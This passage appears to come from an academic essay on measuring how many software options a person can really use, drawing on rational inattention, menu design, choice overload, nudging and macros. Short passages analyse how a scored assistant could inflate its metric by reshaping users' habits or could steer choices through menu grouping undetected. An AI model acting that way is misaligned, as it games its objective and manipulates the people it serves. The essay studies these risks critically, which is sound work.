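Refusals can help to correct the estimate, but they are ambiguous. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to someone's work. A person may refuse a change because it isn't worth much or because it would take too long to check. In the model, the probability of acceptance is

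σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

where σ is the logistic function, ΔV is the gain in value, d is how far the proposal lies from the present state, g turns that distance into a burden, ρ is how heavily the burden weighs on this person, and κ is how decisively they respond. Zhu and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the person will probably refuse. In their illustration, acceptance falls to 50% at a distance of 2. The most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the person accepts only about one time in six.

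The same reasoning suggests that an assistant will learn little about where a person's abilities end if it offers only what they are sure to accept. Applying the model to chunks would require measuring distance in the person's own units, since a long familiar sequence may be quicker to check than a short strange one. Zhu and colleagues' planner did better than simpler ones when checking was the main obstacle, but all the users were simulated. Real people might lose patience with an assistant that kept making proposals they were likely to refuse.

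## Should options that fit a person's existing categories count as cheaper?

The divergence from the default policy puts a price on each option. Someone who is certain to choose action a has shifted all the probability onto it, so the divergence comes to

log2(1/p0(a)) bits

Always choosing a familiar action that a person takes a quarter of the time by default requires 2 bits of information, while always choosing an unfamiliar one that they take once in 256 times requires 8. The person would consider four ideas on average to reach the familiar action and 256 to reach the unfamiliar one. A gap remains even if we tolerate some mistakes, since choosing the familiar action nine times in ten requires 1.4 bits and choosing the unfamiliar one as often requires 6.7.

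To estimate someone's options, we could set a limit, say 3 bits per decision, and count only the options within it. Because the default probabilities add up to one, no more than eight options can need 3 bits or less, and in general no more than 2^B can need B bits or less. So nobody can be familiar with everything at once, since when one option comes to need fewer bits, others need more.

### What the prices get right

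An option's default probability helps to predict how often people choose it. Under time pressure, people lean towards their most common action, as the experiments with images and keys showed. Economists study the same trade-off as rational inattention, and they have found that the exponential formula matches a standard model of consumer choice, the multinomial logit, with an added term that favours familiar options. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) write this term as the logarithm of the default probability, added to the option's value. The term can outweigh a difference in value. At β = 3, a person will choose a command worth 0 with a default probability of 1/4 about three times as often as a command worth 1 with a default probability of 1/256.

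Counting the bits each option requires also keeps an assistant from getting credit for options that nobody can use. If it added a hundred commands, each with a default probability of one in 10,000, selecting any one of them would require 13.3 bits, far above a 3-bit limit.

In the model from *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025), people drift by default towards features common among the available options when those options are hard to identify, and towards their own usual behaviour when the situation is hard to learn. A log of someone's habits may therefore give a wrong estimate of how easy each option is for them to choose in a program they have just opened for the first time.

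### Options that resemble familiar ones

The price depends only on the default probability, so two commands with the same probability have the same price, even if one closely resembles something the person does every day. That seems wrong, because someone who often exports documents to one format can probably guess where to find the command for another.

Fosgerau and colleagues provide a way to include resemblance. They showed that any model in which people pick the option with the highest value plus a random error is equivalent to a model with some information cost. One such cost puts options into groups. It follows from their equations that the price of choosing action a for certain is then

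k log2(1/p0(a)) + (1 − k) log2(1/p0(group))

where p0(group) is how often the person takes any action from that group by default, and k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 1 we get the original price back. At k = 0.5, a command with a default probability of 1/256 costs 4.5 bits if it belongs to a group that the person uses half the time, and 8 bits if it is alone in its group. The justification is that looking at one option also informs people about its neighbours. A shopper who inspects one vegetable learns something about how fresh the others are.

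In a simulation, Fosgerau and colleagues gave five options random values from the same range and put three in one group and two in another. With the ordinary cost, the chooser took each option 20% of the time and found the best one 28.3% of the time. With grouping at k = 0.5, the chooser took each option in the larger group 22.1% of the time and each in the smaller group 16.9%, and found the best one 35.5% of the time. Being in a larger group can therefore make an option more popular without making it any better. The simulation isn't evidence that grouping makes people more efficient, because the grouped cost is lower for the same behaviour.

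Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, object that costs of this kind don't generally describe learning, because less information can cost more. For example, an office worker handles invoices and letters equally often, with one command for each, both in the same menu. At k = 0.5 this costs 0.5 bits. If the worker handles half the invoices with an equivalent command from another menu, the cost rises to 0.66 bits, although the worker's actions distinguish the documents no better. This is a serious defect in a theory of learning, but it may matter less in a theory of the effort of picking an action, since going to a different menu takes effort even when it reveals nothing about the document.

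Resemblance also affects how easily people tell situations apart. If mutual information measures the effort this takes, any two equally likely situations are equally hard to distinguish. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, point to a classic experiment in which people had to say quickly whether a two-digit number was larger or smaller than a threshold such as 65. They were slower and made more mistakes when the number was close to the threshold, and this didn't depend only on whether the two numbers shared a first digit. Mutual information predicts the same accuracy for every number on a given side of the threshold.

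Hébert and Woodford instead define neighbourhoods of similar situations and assign a cost to telling situations apart within each one. Suppose there are four equally likely shades of grey, ordered from light to dark, and each adjacent pair forms a neighbourhood. Separating the two light shades from the two dark ones takes one bit of mutual information, and so does separating the first and third shades from the second and fourth. With neighbourhood costs, the light-dark split costs a third as much as the alternating split, because it separates only the middle pair, while the alternating split separates all three pairs.

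Nested Shannon entropy, a cost of information proposed by Bloedel and colleagues, comes closest to addressing this section's question, and it can make distinctions cheaper when they fit a person's existing categories. The person first learns which category a situation belongs to and then learns about the situation within that category, and each bit about the category can cost less than a bit within it. Suppose there are eight categories of eight situations, all equally likely, and a bit about the category costs half a unit while a bit within it costs one unit. A rule that treats four of the categories one way and four another needs one bit about the category, so it costs half a unit. A rule that divides every category down the middle also needs one bit, but it costs a whole unit because that bit is about the situation within the category.

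The perceptual experiments favour a measure of effort that depends on resemblance. On the other side, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Rational Inattention*, show that mutual information is the only measure consistent with coherent prediction when one divides situations more finely. But this result doesn't settle how much effort people spend, and Hébert and Woodford make a similar complaint about borrowing the measure from communications engineering. To use a resemblance-based measure, someone has to specify the groups or neighbourhoods, as well as k or the effort each bit takes, and these may differ from person to person.

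### A habit is not an inability

As with the keystroke log, an option may be rare only because the person seldom wants it. Amartya Sen makes a similar point in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) by comparing someone who starves with someone who fasts. Both go without food, but the person who fasts could eat. If we judged how hard an option is for someone only by how often they choose it, we would treat these two people alike.

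The estimate should depend on how likely an option is to come to mind when the person needs its result, not on how often they have needed that result. Suppose someone leaves a building by the fire exit once in a thousand times. The exit's default probability is 1/1,000, so it takes about 10 bits to specify. But when the alarm sounds, half of their first impulses may be to head for that exit, and then it takes only 1 bit. Estimating this way also makes categories more important, because they link a kind of job to the actions that suit it.

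The estimate should also use the easiest route to an option. Suppose a person opens a program's search box one time in eight by default and then has to choose among four equally likely search words. Reaching a command this way takes 5 bits, 3 to open the search box and 2 to choose the word. If reaching the same command by memory takes 8 bits, the estimate should be 5.

One can also offer a reward and see whether the person manages to reach the option. However, extrapolating from small rewards to large ones is risky. If someone choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time for a reward of 1, the mutual-information model predicts 69% for a reward of 2 and 84% for a reward of 4. Hébert and Woodford cite experiments by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, in which people judged whether a screen held more red or more blue balls, with 51 of one colour and 49 of the other. Their accuracy responded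 less to rewards than the model predicts. An estimate that assumes people could reach every mentally demanding option if they cared enough would probably be too high.

### When an assistant sets the prices

An assistant that recommends, hides and rearranges options changes which ones a person thinks of. If its score depends on how much effort each option is assumed to take, it can raise the score by changing the person's habits.

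Suppose a person needs eight commands. They need one of them half the time, another a quarter of the time, another an eighth, another a sixteenth, and the last four one time in 64 each. With a default that matches these needs, only three commands fall within a 3-bit limit. An assistant scored on this count could raise it to eight by training the person to think of all the commands equally often. But the person's everyday work would become harder, because each choice would take an average of 3 bits instead of 2.

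Engh shows that a designer can make people better off without estimating what they value, by showing them more of what they already choose. This is useful when their choices reflect what they want. But if they choose something mainly because they have seen it often, showing it more will strengthen the habit, and an assistant that looks only at demand can't distinguish the two cases.

Heitzig and Potham recognise the general problem that a system acting on their measure will influence its own reward, and that its predictions about people will change what those people do. They suggest that using the model to answer counterfactual questions might help with the predictions. The difficulty of each option could always be measured against the default the person would have had without the assistant. The assistant would then gain nothing by manipulating the person's habits, but it would also get no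 reward for teaching.

### Learning lowers the price

An estimate that gives unfamiliar options less weight because they take more effort can also account for that effort falling with practice. If it includes only the effort needed today, it gives an assistant no reason to introduce anything new and seems to reward the assistant for keeping people as they are.

Suppose a command takes 8 bits of effort now and 2 bits once the person has learned it, and learning it takes 60 bits. Each use after learning saves 6 bits, so the total after ten uses is 80 bits with or without learning. After 100 uses, it is 260 bits with learning and 800 without.

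Whether the command is worth learning depends on the time horizon. Someone who needs it once a month breaks even in ten months, but someone who needs it twice a year takes five years, by which time the program may have changed. If the person discounts future uses, so that each counts for 95% as much as the one before, the number needed to break even rises from 10 to 14. If each counts for 90% or less, the savings never add up to more than 60 bits.

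The 60 bits are an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out the effect on other commands. For a command to take 2 bits, its probability under the default must be 1/4. Raising it from 1/256 to 1/4 leaves less probability for the other commands, so each of them takes 0.41 bits more. If the person uses the new command for one choice in ten, the other nine take an extra 3.7 bits in total, and it takes 26 uses to recover the 60 bits. If they use it for fewer than about one choice in 16, the new default adds more bits than it saves, and they never recover the 60.

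Categories reduce this problem. If the new command is for formatting, it needs a quarter of the default only when the person has a formatting job, so commands for sending email don't become harder to choose. This is a further reason to treat options that fit a person's categories as easier to choose, in addition to the fact that they may be easier to find at first.

### Three counts of the same program

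We can count the options in the 64-command program in three ways. Assume that six commands take 2 bits each when the relevant job comes up, the other 58 take 8, and the person's budget is 3 bits. Of the 58, the person would have a use for 12 once a month and for 20 once every four months, and would never need the other 26. Each of the 58 takes 60 bits to learn and 2 bits afterwards. We ignore any crowding within categories.

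| Count | What it includes | Result | How an assistant could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Everything the program can do | 64 | By adding commands nobody will find |
| Usable now | Commands within the person's budget | 6 | By training the person to think of more commands than they need |
| Usable after learning | Those six, plus commands that would repay the effort of learning them | 6 over six months, 18 over a year, 38 over four years | By assuming that people will learn things they never do |

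The count of usable commands suits decisions about what to show on the screen today. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing a command for good, the count after learning, taken over a long horizon, is a better guide. Even that count leaves out the 26 commands the person doesn't expect to need, and people are often wrong about what they will need. It also holds only if the person has effort to spare, since learning 32 commands would take 1,920 bits.

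An assistant that looks ahead can consider both how difficult options are for a person now and the value of learning. Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective adds up people's power across future moments, so if the model of a person includes learning, their power rises as options become easier for them. The designer chooses a discount factor that determines how much these later gains count. Another parameter makes the system prefer power that stays steady over time, which could make it less likely to slow someone down while they learn. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition and do not derive it.

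### Counting freedom

Economists and philosophers have tried to measure how much freedom a set of options offers, and some of their results apply to abilities. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three assumptions:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, because they leave no choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
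- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They prove from these that the set with more options always offers more freedom, a rule they call naive. Counting the available commands applies this rule.

For abilities, all three assumptions are doubtful. A person gets more from a command they can use than from one they can't. If they already have a command that takes 2 bits, adding one that takes 13 may give them nothing. Adding the same command to two programs can also have different effects, because it competes for attention with whatever is already there.

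The last assumption is questionable even for an ideal user. It implies that if a train alone and a blue car alone offer the same freedom, adding a red car to each leaves them equal. But most people would say that a train and a red car offer more choice than two cars. Critics of the multinomial logit model make a similar objection using red and blue buses, and a common remedy is to group options.

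Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) accounts for resemblance by valuing a set at the total weight of its members' attributes, counting each attribute once. If being a train and being a car each have a weight of 3, and being one particular vehicle has a weight of 1, the train and the red car score 8, and the two cars score 5. Simple counting is the special case in which every option has a single attribute that no other option shares.

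This transfers well to the outcomes a person can bring about, but not to how easily they can do so, because a command with a unique result gets full weight even if nobody can find it. Ease of use can also conflict with diversity, since the options that best fit a person's categories are the easiest to use but tend to resemble what the person already has. An assistant that considers only ease of use will keep offering variations on familiar commands, while one that considers only diversity will offer odd ones. A sensible score needs both, for example by weighting each new outcome by how reliably the person can reach it.

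James Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* compares sets of options across a range of preferences a person might have. One set offers more effective freedom than another if, for each of those preferences, it contains something better than everything in the other set. If there is only one possible preference, only the best option matters. With other collections of preferences, the method can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's counting. An estimate of a person's options can consider many possible preferences in the same way, and goal-attainment power does much the same with goals. But Foster's comparison assumes that the person will find and choose the best option in the set, and people with limited attention often don't.

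### Habits that adapt to circumstances

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, without deliberately choosing to want less. Sen has argued that people who have long been deprived may learn to want little, so their satisfaction hides what they lack. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water. Because they had known nothing else, they felt no anger about their situation until a government programme reached them.

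Defaults can adapt in the same way. Suppose an administrator blocks a command for two years and the person gives up trying it, so that choosing it requires 8 bits instead of 2. When the administrator lifts the block, the command is available again but still exceeds a 3-bit budget. An assistant that counted only commands within that budget would see no loss in deleting it, although the person lost the use of it through someone else's decision. So the warning against taking an adapted state as the baseline applies to abilities as well as preferences.

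Elster's suspicion of adaptation applies less well to defaults. A preference that shrinks to fit what is possible may be a sign that something has gone wrong, but a default that fits a person's circumstances is usually just efficient. Someone who stops thinking of a command they never need loses very little. To tell harmless adaptation from harmful, we have to know why the person stopped using the command, and we can't learn that just from how much effort it would now take them to use it.

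Nussbaum responds to adapted preferences by listing central capabilities that everyone should have, whatever they want. For a program, a short list of protected outcomes, such as being able to export one's own work, would be feasible, though nobody could write such a list for its commands. Nussbaum also distinguishes trained abilities from combined capabilities, which require both the ability and outside conditions that allow its use. Combined capabilities are close to the options that are usable now. The person whose command was blocked had the trained ability but lacked the outside conditions.

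Testing whether a default has adapted is easier than testing whether a preference has. An assistant can show the person the command when a suitable job comes up, let them try it a few times, and see whether they keep using it unprompted. If they do, the earlier estimate of its difficulty reflected a lack of exposure. If they don't, they may have no use for the command or not have had enough practice yet.

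## How long should a menu be, and does grouping its items help?

An assistant that shows people options has to decide how many to show at once and how to arrange them. The longest menu always scores highest on empowerment, because every extra item with its own result adds to the score. Heitzig and Potham proved that goal-attainment power, by contrast, has a best menu length, because people are less likely to pick the right item as the menu grows.

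### The best length for a flat list

Take a menu of k items, each with its own certain result, and a person who wants exactly one of those results. The wanted item is worth 1 to them and the others are worth nothing. The person makes a Boltzmann choice, which is the exponential formula with an even default, so they pick the right item with probability

C = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1)

There are k possible goals and the person does equally well at each, so their power is

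I = log2(k C^ζ) = log2 k + ζ log2 C

A further item raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(exp(β) + k − 1), which gives a best length of

k = (exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, power peaks at 2.40 bits with a menu of about 19 items. The peak is broad. Ten items give 2.25 bits and thirty give 2.33, so a system that only softly maximises power would often choose a menu in that range. Menus of 6 and 64 items give almost the same power (1.94 and 1.90 bits), and a person with 364 items has no more power than a person with one.

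The best menu length is about six items at β = 2 and 54 at β = 4, so an assistant that misjudges β by one unit will make the menu about three times too long or too short.

The best menu length depends just as much on ζ, the weight given to reliability. At the best length for ζ = 2, the person picks the right item only 53% of the time. In general, the success rate at the best length is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ. With ζ = 3 the best menu has nine or ten items and a success rate of about 70%, and with ζ = 10 it has two items and a success rate of 95%. With ζ = 1 there is no best length, since power keeps rising towards 4.33 bits as the menu grows. So the warning against long menus depends on a judgement about how much reliability matters, as well as on facts about people. Heitzig and Potham's symmetry argument for ζ = 2 doesn't settle whether missing the right item nearly half the time is acceptable.

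The formula also assumes that the person attends to every item equally, but a long menu does little harm to someone who can ignore most of it. Suppose 19 of 64 items are familiar and share 90% of the default, while the other 45 share the remaining 10%. At β = 3, the full menu then gives 2.27 bits, compared with 1.90 when the default is even and 2.40 when the menu shows only the familiar items.

### Splitting the list into groups

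Heitzig and Potham don't calculate the effect of grouping a menu's items, but their formula extends to it easily. If the 64 items are split into eight groups of eight, the person first picks a group and then an item. At β = 3, the person picks the right item from a group of eight 74% of the time. If they pick the right group just as reliably, they get both right 55% of the time, compared with 24% for the flat list, and their power rises from 1.90 to 4.27 bits.

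That overstates the benefit of grouping, because it gives the right group a value of 1 even though a person who opens it will still miss the item a quarter of the time. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the value of an intermediate choice is the chance of succeeding after it, which here is 0.74. This lower value makes the right group stand out less, so the person finds it 57% of the time, succeeds overall 42% of the time and has 3.51 bits of power.

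The same calculation works for deeper menus. The last column shows how many labels a person would read on average if they went down each list in order until they found the right one.

| Arrangement of 64 items | Success, if groups are as easy to pick as items | Power | Power, if a group is worth only the success that follows | Labels read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 24% | 1.90 | 1.90 | 32.5 |
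| Eight groups of eight | 55% | 4.27 | 3.51 | 9 |
| Three levels of four | 66% | 4.80 | 4.15 | 7.5 |
| Six levels of two | 75% | 5.16 | 4.71 | 9 |

This calculation makes a series of six either-or questions the best menu because it leaves out delay, but few people would want to answer six questions every time they changed a font. If each step after the first cuts the person's chance of success by 10%, the third column becomes 3.97 bits for two levels, 4.19 for three and 3.64 for six. The best depth therefore depends on the value of the time each extra step takes, which the formula needs as an input.

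Grouping helps here only because the calculation lets people bring the same β to each of two choices. In the flat list, the person's choice carries 0.67 bits about which item they wanted. With eight groups that are as easy to pick as items, it carries 2.53 bits: 1.45 from choosing the group and, on the 74% of occasions when the group is right, another 1.45 from choosing the item. This fits the chain rule, under which splitting a choice into levels cannot lower the total information. Someone whose choice from the flat list carried the same 2.53 bits would be right 58% of the time, slightly more often than with groups, but they would need a β of about 4.5. If the extra time would have raised their β on the flat list to 4.5 or more, they would gain nothing from the groups.

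### When the groups are unfamiliar

All of this assumes that people know which group each item belongs to. A person who wants page numbers may not know whether to look under "Insert" or "Layout". If β is only 1 when they choose the group, they find the right one 28% of the time, and their power falls to 1.46 bits, well below the flat list. It falls to 0.91 bits if the group is valued only at the chance of success that follows. The two arrangements give equal power when the person picks the right group about one time in three. That is better than the one in eight expected from guessing, but it isn't a demanding standard. A designer could check whether a menu meets it by asking a few people where they would look for each command.

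The calculation also assumes that people who open the wrong group can't go back. In practice, people can usually close a menu and open another, so opening the wrong group does less harm than these figures suggest.

Heitzig and Potham let β vary between situations, and point out that this gives an assistant a reason to create situations in which people choose more precisely. In a menu, it can do this by using headings that people already understand. An assistant that assumed β was constant would not distinguish good headings from bad ones, and would treat any eight groups of eight as an improvement.

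They also sketch a way for an assistant to form the groups itself. The assistant has k buttons, each of which commits it to one way of behaving. It starts with k goals chosen at random, one per button, and works out the best behaviour for each. It then assigns every possible goal to the button that serves it best, works out the best behaviour for each button's set of goals, and repeats these two steps until the sets stop changing. Like the simulated shop, this method groups things by what to do about them. But it assumes a perfectly rational user who always presses the best button, so it doesn't account for familiarity. Two goals could share a button because the same behaviour serves both, even if nobody would think to look for them together.

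### Search time and Hick's law

The formula models every difficulty as more mistakes. In practice, someone who knows the name of the command they want will usually find it, even in a list of 64, but finding it takes longer.

The best-known rule about time and the number of options is Hick's law, also called the Hick-Hyman law. It states that the time to choose among n equally likely options grows with the logarithm of n:

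T = a + b log2 n

Here a is a fixed time for each choice and b is the time per bit. Choosing one item from 64 takes a + 6b. Choosing one of eight groups and then one of the eight items in it takes 2a + 6b, which is longer. If Hick's law applied to every menu, grouping would always slow people down.

The law describes practised choices, where people already know which response goes with which signal and don't have to search. Someone who has never used a menu has to read it, which takes longer the more labels there are. On average, they will read 32.5 labels in the flat list and nine in eight groups of eight. If each label takes a quarter of a second to read, an invented but plausible figure, that is about eight seconds versus just over two. Groups therefore suit people who still have to search, while people who know where each item is would be slightly faster with a flat list, provided it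 fits on the screen. Three levels of four would save searchers only another 1.5 labels, and the extra step would probably cancel that saving.

It is also unclear whether the number of options itself slows practised people down. In their experiment with six images and seven keys, Liu and Gershman found that people who used more keys took longer to respond, as Hick's law predicts. When they analysed the number of keys and policy complexity together, each extra bit of complexity was associated with about 0.38 seconds more response time, and each extra key with only 0.015 seconds more. The effect of the keys was no longer statistically clear when they changed the rule for counting which keys a person had used. They suggest that policy complexity may explain much of the effect described by Hick's law. If so, a long menu needn't slow down someone who uses the same few items whatever the job, and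 a short menu could still be slow to use if each item suits only one kind of job.

### Do long menus put people off?

Too many options might also discourage people from choosing, or leave them less happy with what they chose. Psychologists call this choice overload. In the study that made the idea famous, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30% bought a jam when the table held six kinds, and 3% did when it held 24. In a second experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six.

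Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where a positive number means overload. Attempts to repeat the jam and chocolate studies had also failed to find overload. The effect did not depend on the size of the larger set, whether they tested for a steady trend or for a curve with a best length in the middle.

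The results varied more than chance would explain, so an average of zero could hide real effects in both directions. Much of the variation came from a few extreme studies. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest effects, the share of variation that reflected real differences between studies fell from 68% to 22%. They also found that overload was more common in published studies than unpublished ones, and in older studies than newer ones. This suggests that journals favoured the surprising result at first.

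Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, examined 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants and reached a different conclusion. They found a significant overall effect after accounting for four factors. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people were mainly trying to save effort. Later analyses have supported both conclusions.

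The two teams disagree less than it seems, because both found that the effect of more options depends on how well people know what they want. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis, people with expertise or clear preferences did better with more options. Individual studies they review also fit the bounded-rationality models in other respects. Two found overload only under time pressure, although one of these compared only 21 people. Another found that more options reduced satisfaction only when each option's description listed many features.

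Heitzig and Potham's formula could produce these mixed results. Lengthening a menu from seven items to 34 lowers power by 0.91 bits at β = 2, but raises it by 0.23 bits at β = 3 and by 1.22 bits at β = 4. If β differed between experiments, the effects would have different signs and might well average out to zero. But mixed results give the formula little support, because it can fit a loss, a gain or no change. To test it, an experimenter would have to estimate each person's β from short menus and then predict the length at which that person starts to do worse.

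Most of these experiments measured whether people were satisfied or whether they chose anything at all, and the participants typically had no particular item in mind. Goal-attainment power instead concerns people who know what they want and may fail to get it. Someone can be pleased with a jam without having found the best one, or annoyed by a menu even though they found exactly the command they needed. So the evidence on overload doesn't justify a fixed limit on the number of options, but it does suggest showing fewer to people who are in a hurry or don't yet know what they are looking for.

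### What categories do to satisfaction and to choices

Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar tested grouping directly in 2008, with coffees among other products. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that more options made people less satisfied only if the options weren't already sorted into categories, and only if people didn't know the product well. When five coffees were compared with 50, the effect was 0.64 for people without settled preferences and 0.09 for those who knew what they liked.

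This supports grouping for newcomers, and the reading-time argument would explain it. It is harder to reconcile with the calculation for unfamiliar groups, in which newcomers did worst. The difference is probably that these newcomers didn't know the items, while those in the calculation didn't know the headings. A person who has never compared 50 coffees may still understand a heading such as "dark roast". Missing categories can't fully explain overload, though. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that most studies that found no overload hadn't sorted the options either.

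How a menu groups its items also affects which ones people choose, an effect called partition dependence. Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb found in 2005 that people tend to spread their choices across whatever groups they see, so grouping the same items differently changes what they choose.

Grouping a menu's items can change how often each is chosen, even by people with no preference. Suppose a menu has eight equally good items, one under its own heading and seven under another. A person who picks a heading at random and then an item at random will choose the lone item half the time and each of the others about 7% of the time. Picking at random from a flat list, the same person would choose each item 12.5% of the time. Grouping makes the lone item seven times as likely to be chosen as any other, without removing, hiding or misdescribing any option.

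### Designing a nudge by calculation

Changes like these are nudges, which alter how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its reward. Designers usually find good nudges by trial and error. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) proposed a way to calculate them from a model of how people think.

Their model treats thinking as a series of small steps, each of which takes some effort and reveals something about the options. After each step, the person either continues or stops and picks the option that looks best so far. A nudge makes some steps easier. The designer specifies how much effort each step takes, which changes are possible, and what the nudge should achieve. A computer then searches for the change that best achieves that goal.

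In the experiment, participants chose among six options, each of which paid an amount that depended on the colour of a ball drawn from 100. Some of the amounts were visible from the start. Uncovering the others often took several clicks, and each click took a point off the participant's score. The computer nudged participants by removing a fixed number of the required clicks, either all from one hidden amount or spread over as many as six. It chose the nudge predicted to give people the most points after subtracting their clicks, assuming that they looked only one step ahead. With these nudges, people made better decisions with less effort.

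The clicks made effort visible, which is useful in a test, but the experimenters set the penalty for each step themselves. Nobody has comparable figures for a person reading a menu. *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), a longer paper by the same three researchers, applies the approach to default options, suggested alternatives and highlighted information, which are closer to what an assistant does on a screen.

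The goal of the nudge is the part of the model that matters most for steering. Callaway and colleagues describe two goals, helping people decide well and getting them to choose a particular option, and the same search works for both. Suppose that two options each have two equally likely payoffs, and that people expect any hidden payoff to be about 5. The first option pays 9 or 1, an average of 5, and the second always pays 6. A designer can truthfully reveal one payoff. Revealing the 9 makes the first option look like an average of 7, while revealing a 6 makes the second look like an average of 5.5. In either case, a person who looks no further will take the option whose payoff was revealed.

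Calculating which nudge will help requires the payoffs that the person is trying to discover, so an assistant can't do it without information about what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham's system avoids this problem by considering every possible goal, but that creates a blind spot.

### Who draws the groups

The power measure ignores which item a menu makes easier to find. Take the menu with one item under its own heading, and assume again that headings are as easy to pick as items. At β = 3, a person who wants the lone item finds it 95% of the time, compared with 74% in the flat list. A person who wants one of the other seven finds it 73% of the time. Power rises from 2.14 to 2.22 bits, so the assistant counts the change as an improvement. The score is the same whichever item stands alone, because Heitzig and Potham require their measure to be neutral between goals. This neutrality protects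 people from an assistant's opinions about what they should want, but it also lets a company give its own product the separate heading without affecting the score.

The measure also leaves out people who are still undecided, because it evaluates how well people would do with each definite goal. The grouping influences undecided people most.

To detect steering, a measure would have to compare arrangements. Let M be the arrangement a person sees. The mutual information I(M;A), calculated separately for people with each goal, shows how strongly the arrangement influences what they choose. Suppose half the users see a menu with the first of the eight items under its own heading, and the other half see one with the second item under its own heading. I(M;A) is 0.26 bits for people with no preference, but averages only 0.02 bits for people who want a particular item and choose with β = 3. An assistant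 that tested its menus only on people with clear instructions would conclude that the grouping hardly mattered.

Some influence is unavoidable. A ballot has to list candidates in some order, and *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) notes that this order has a small but well-documented effect on votes. A high I(M;A) therefore isn't proof of bad intent. Good headings may also change what people choose by helping them notice something they want. To tell help from steering, one would have to record which items people chose more often, then check whether people keep using those items when the arrangement changes or whether the items benefit whoever grouped them. Success rates should be recorded separately for each goal, since the total can rise while some goals become harder to reach.

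The comparison requires varying the menu's arrangement. Shuffling one person's menu every day would show the arrangement's influence, but it would also destroy the familiarity that makes groups useful. It is easier to give different people different arrangements before they have learned one. This works for a company with many users, but not for an assistant that arranges things for a single person.

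That person could choose the groups instead. In *The citizen choice architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) propose that people use nudging techniques on themselves, as a form of self-control that doesn't depend on someone else's good intentions. People who sort their own commands know where they put them, which should raise β at the first step. But they can sort only the commands they know about, so in the 64-command program someone else would still have to decide where the other 58 go.

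## Can macros and shortcuts from an assistant extend what a person can do?

Suppose a person on an open grid moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. Three moves can take them to any of 16 cells, or 4 bits. An assistant offers four macros that each move them five cells in one direction. With three decisions they can now reach 92 cells, or 6.5 bits.

Someone who can plan 15 single moves already reaches 256 cells (8 bits), including all 92 cells, so the macros add nothing for that person. They help people who can make only a few decisions before they lose track or run out of time. A measure that assumes unlimited planning can't detect that benefit.

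The macros also make every decision harder, because the person chooses among eight actions instead of four. The table shows goal-attainment power (ζ = 2, no discounting) when every cell is a possible goal. The person chooses by the exponential formula with an even default, and any action that keeps the goal within reach has a value of 1.

| Actions offered at the three decisions | Cells within reach | Bits for an ideal user | Power at β = 3 | Power at β = 1.5 |
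|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves only | 16 | 4.00 | 3.17 | 1.06 |
| Single moves and macros | 92 | 6.52 | 4.83 | 1.05 |
| Macros for the first two, single moves for the last | 36 | 5.17 | 4.13 | 1.40 |

At β = 3 the macros add about 1.7 bits. At β = 1.5 they add nothing, and below that they do harm. Even at β = 3, people who want one of the original 16 cells reach it less often (56% of the time on average, down from 75%), because they sometimes choose a macro by mistake. Offering the macros first and the single moves last keeps every choice to four actions, which suits people who choose less reliably, but it puts 12 of the 16 nearby cells out of reach.

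### Macros that can stop early

A macro that always runs for five cells is no use when a wall is three cells away. If the person can stop it after any number of cells, three decisions reach 361 cells instead of 92. That is more than the 256 cells that 15 single moves can reach, because those moves always end an odd number of steps away, while macros that can be stopped early can end an odd or even number of steps away. But the person has to watch the macro run and judge when to stop it, so each decision has 20 possible results.

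Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard account of such macros in 1999, for programs that learn from rewards. They called them options, a technical term unrelated to counting a person's options. Each has three parts: the states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "walk to the door" is an option that takes a different number of steps from different places. A single action is an option that stops after one step.

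As long as the single actions remain available, adding options doesn't change the best score an ideal planner can reach, just as the macros added nothing to the 256 cells, but it can make a good plan quicker to find. Sutton, Precup and Singh also proved that an agent does at least as well by dropping an option whenever switching looks better as by always letting it finish. The proof assumes that the agent knows how good each course of action is and can check at every step without any time or effort. But people usually start a macro to avoid checking. If it finishes in half a second, they can't interrupt it anyway, and any choices along the way are settled before they see them.

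### Sharing control of a machine

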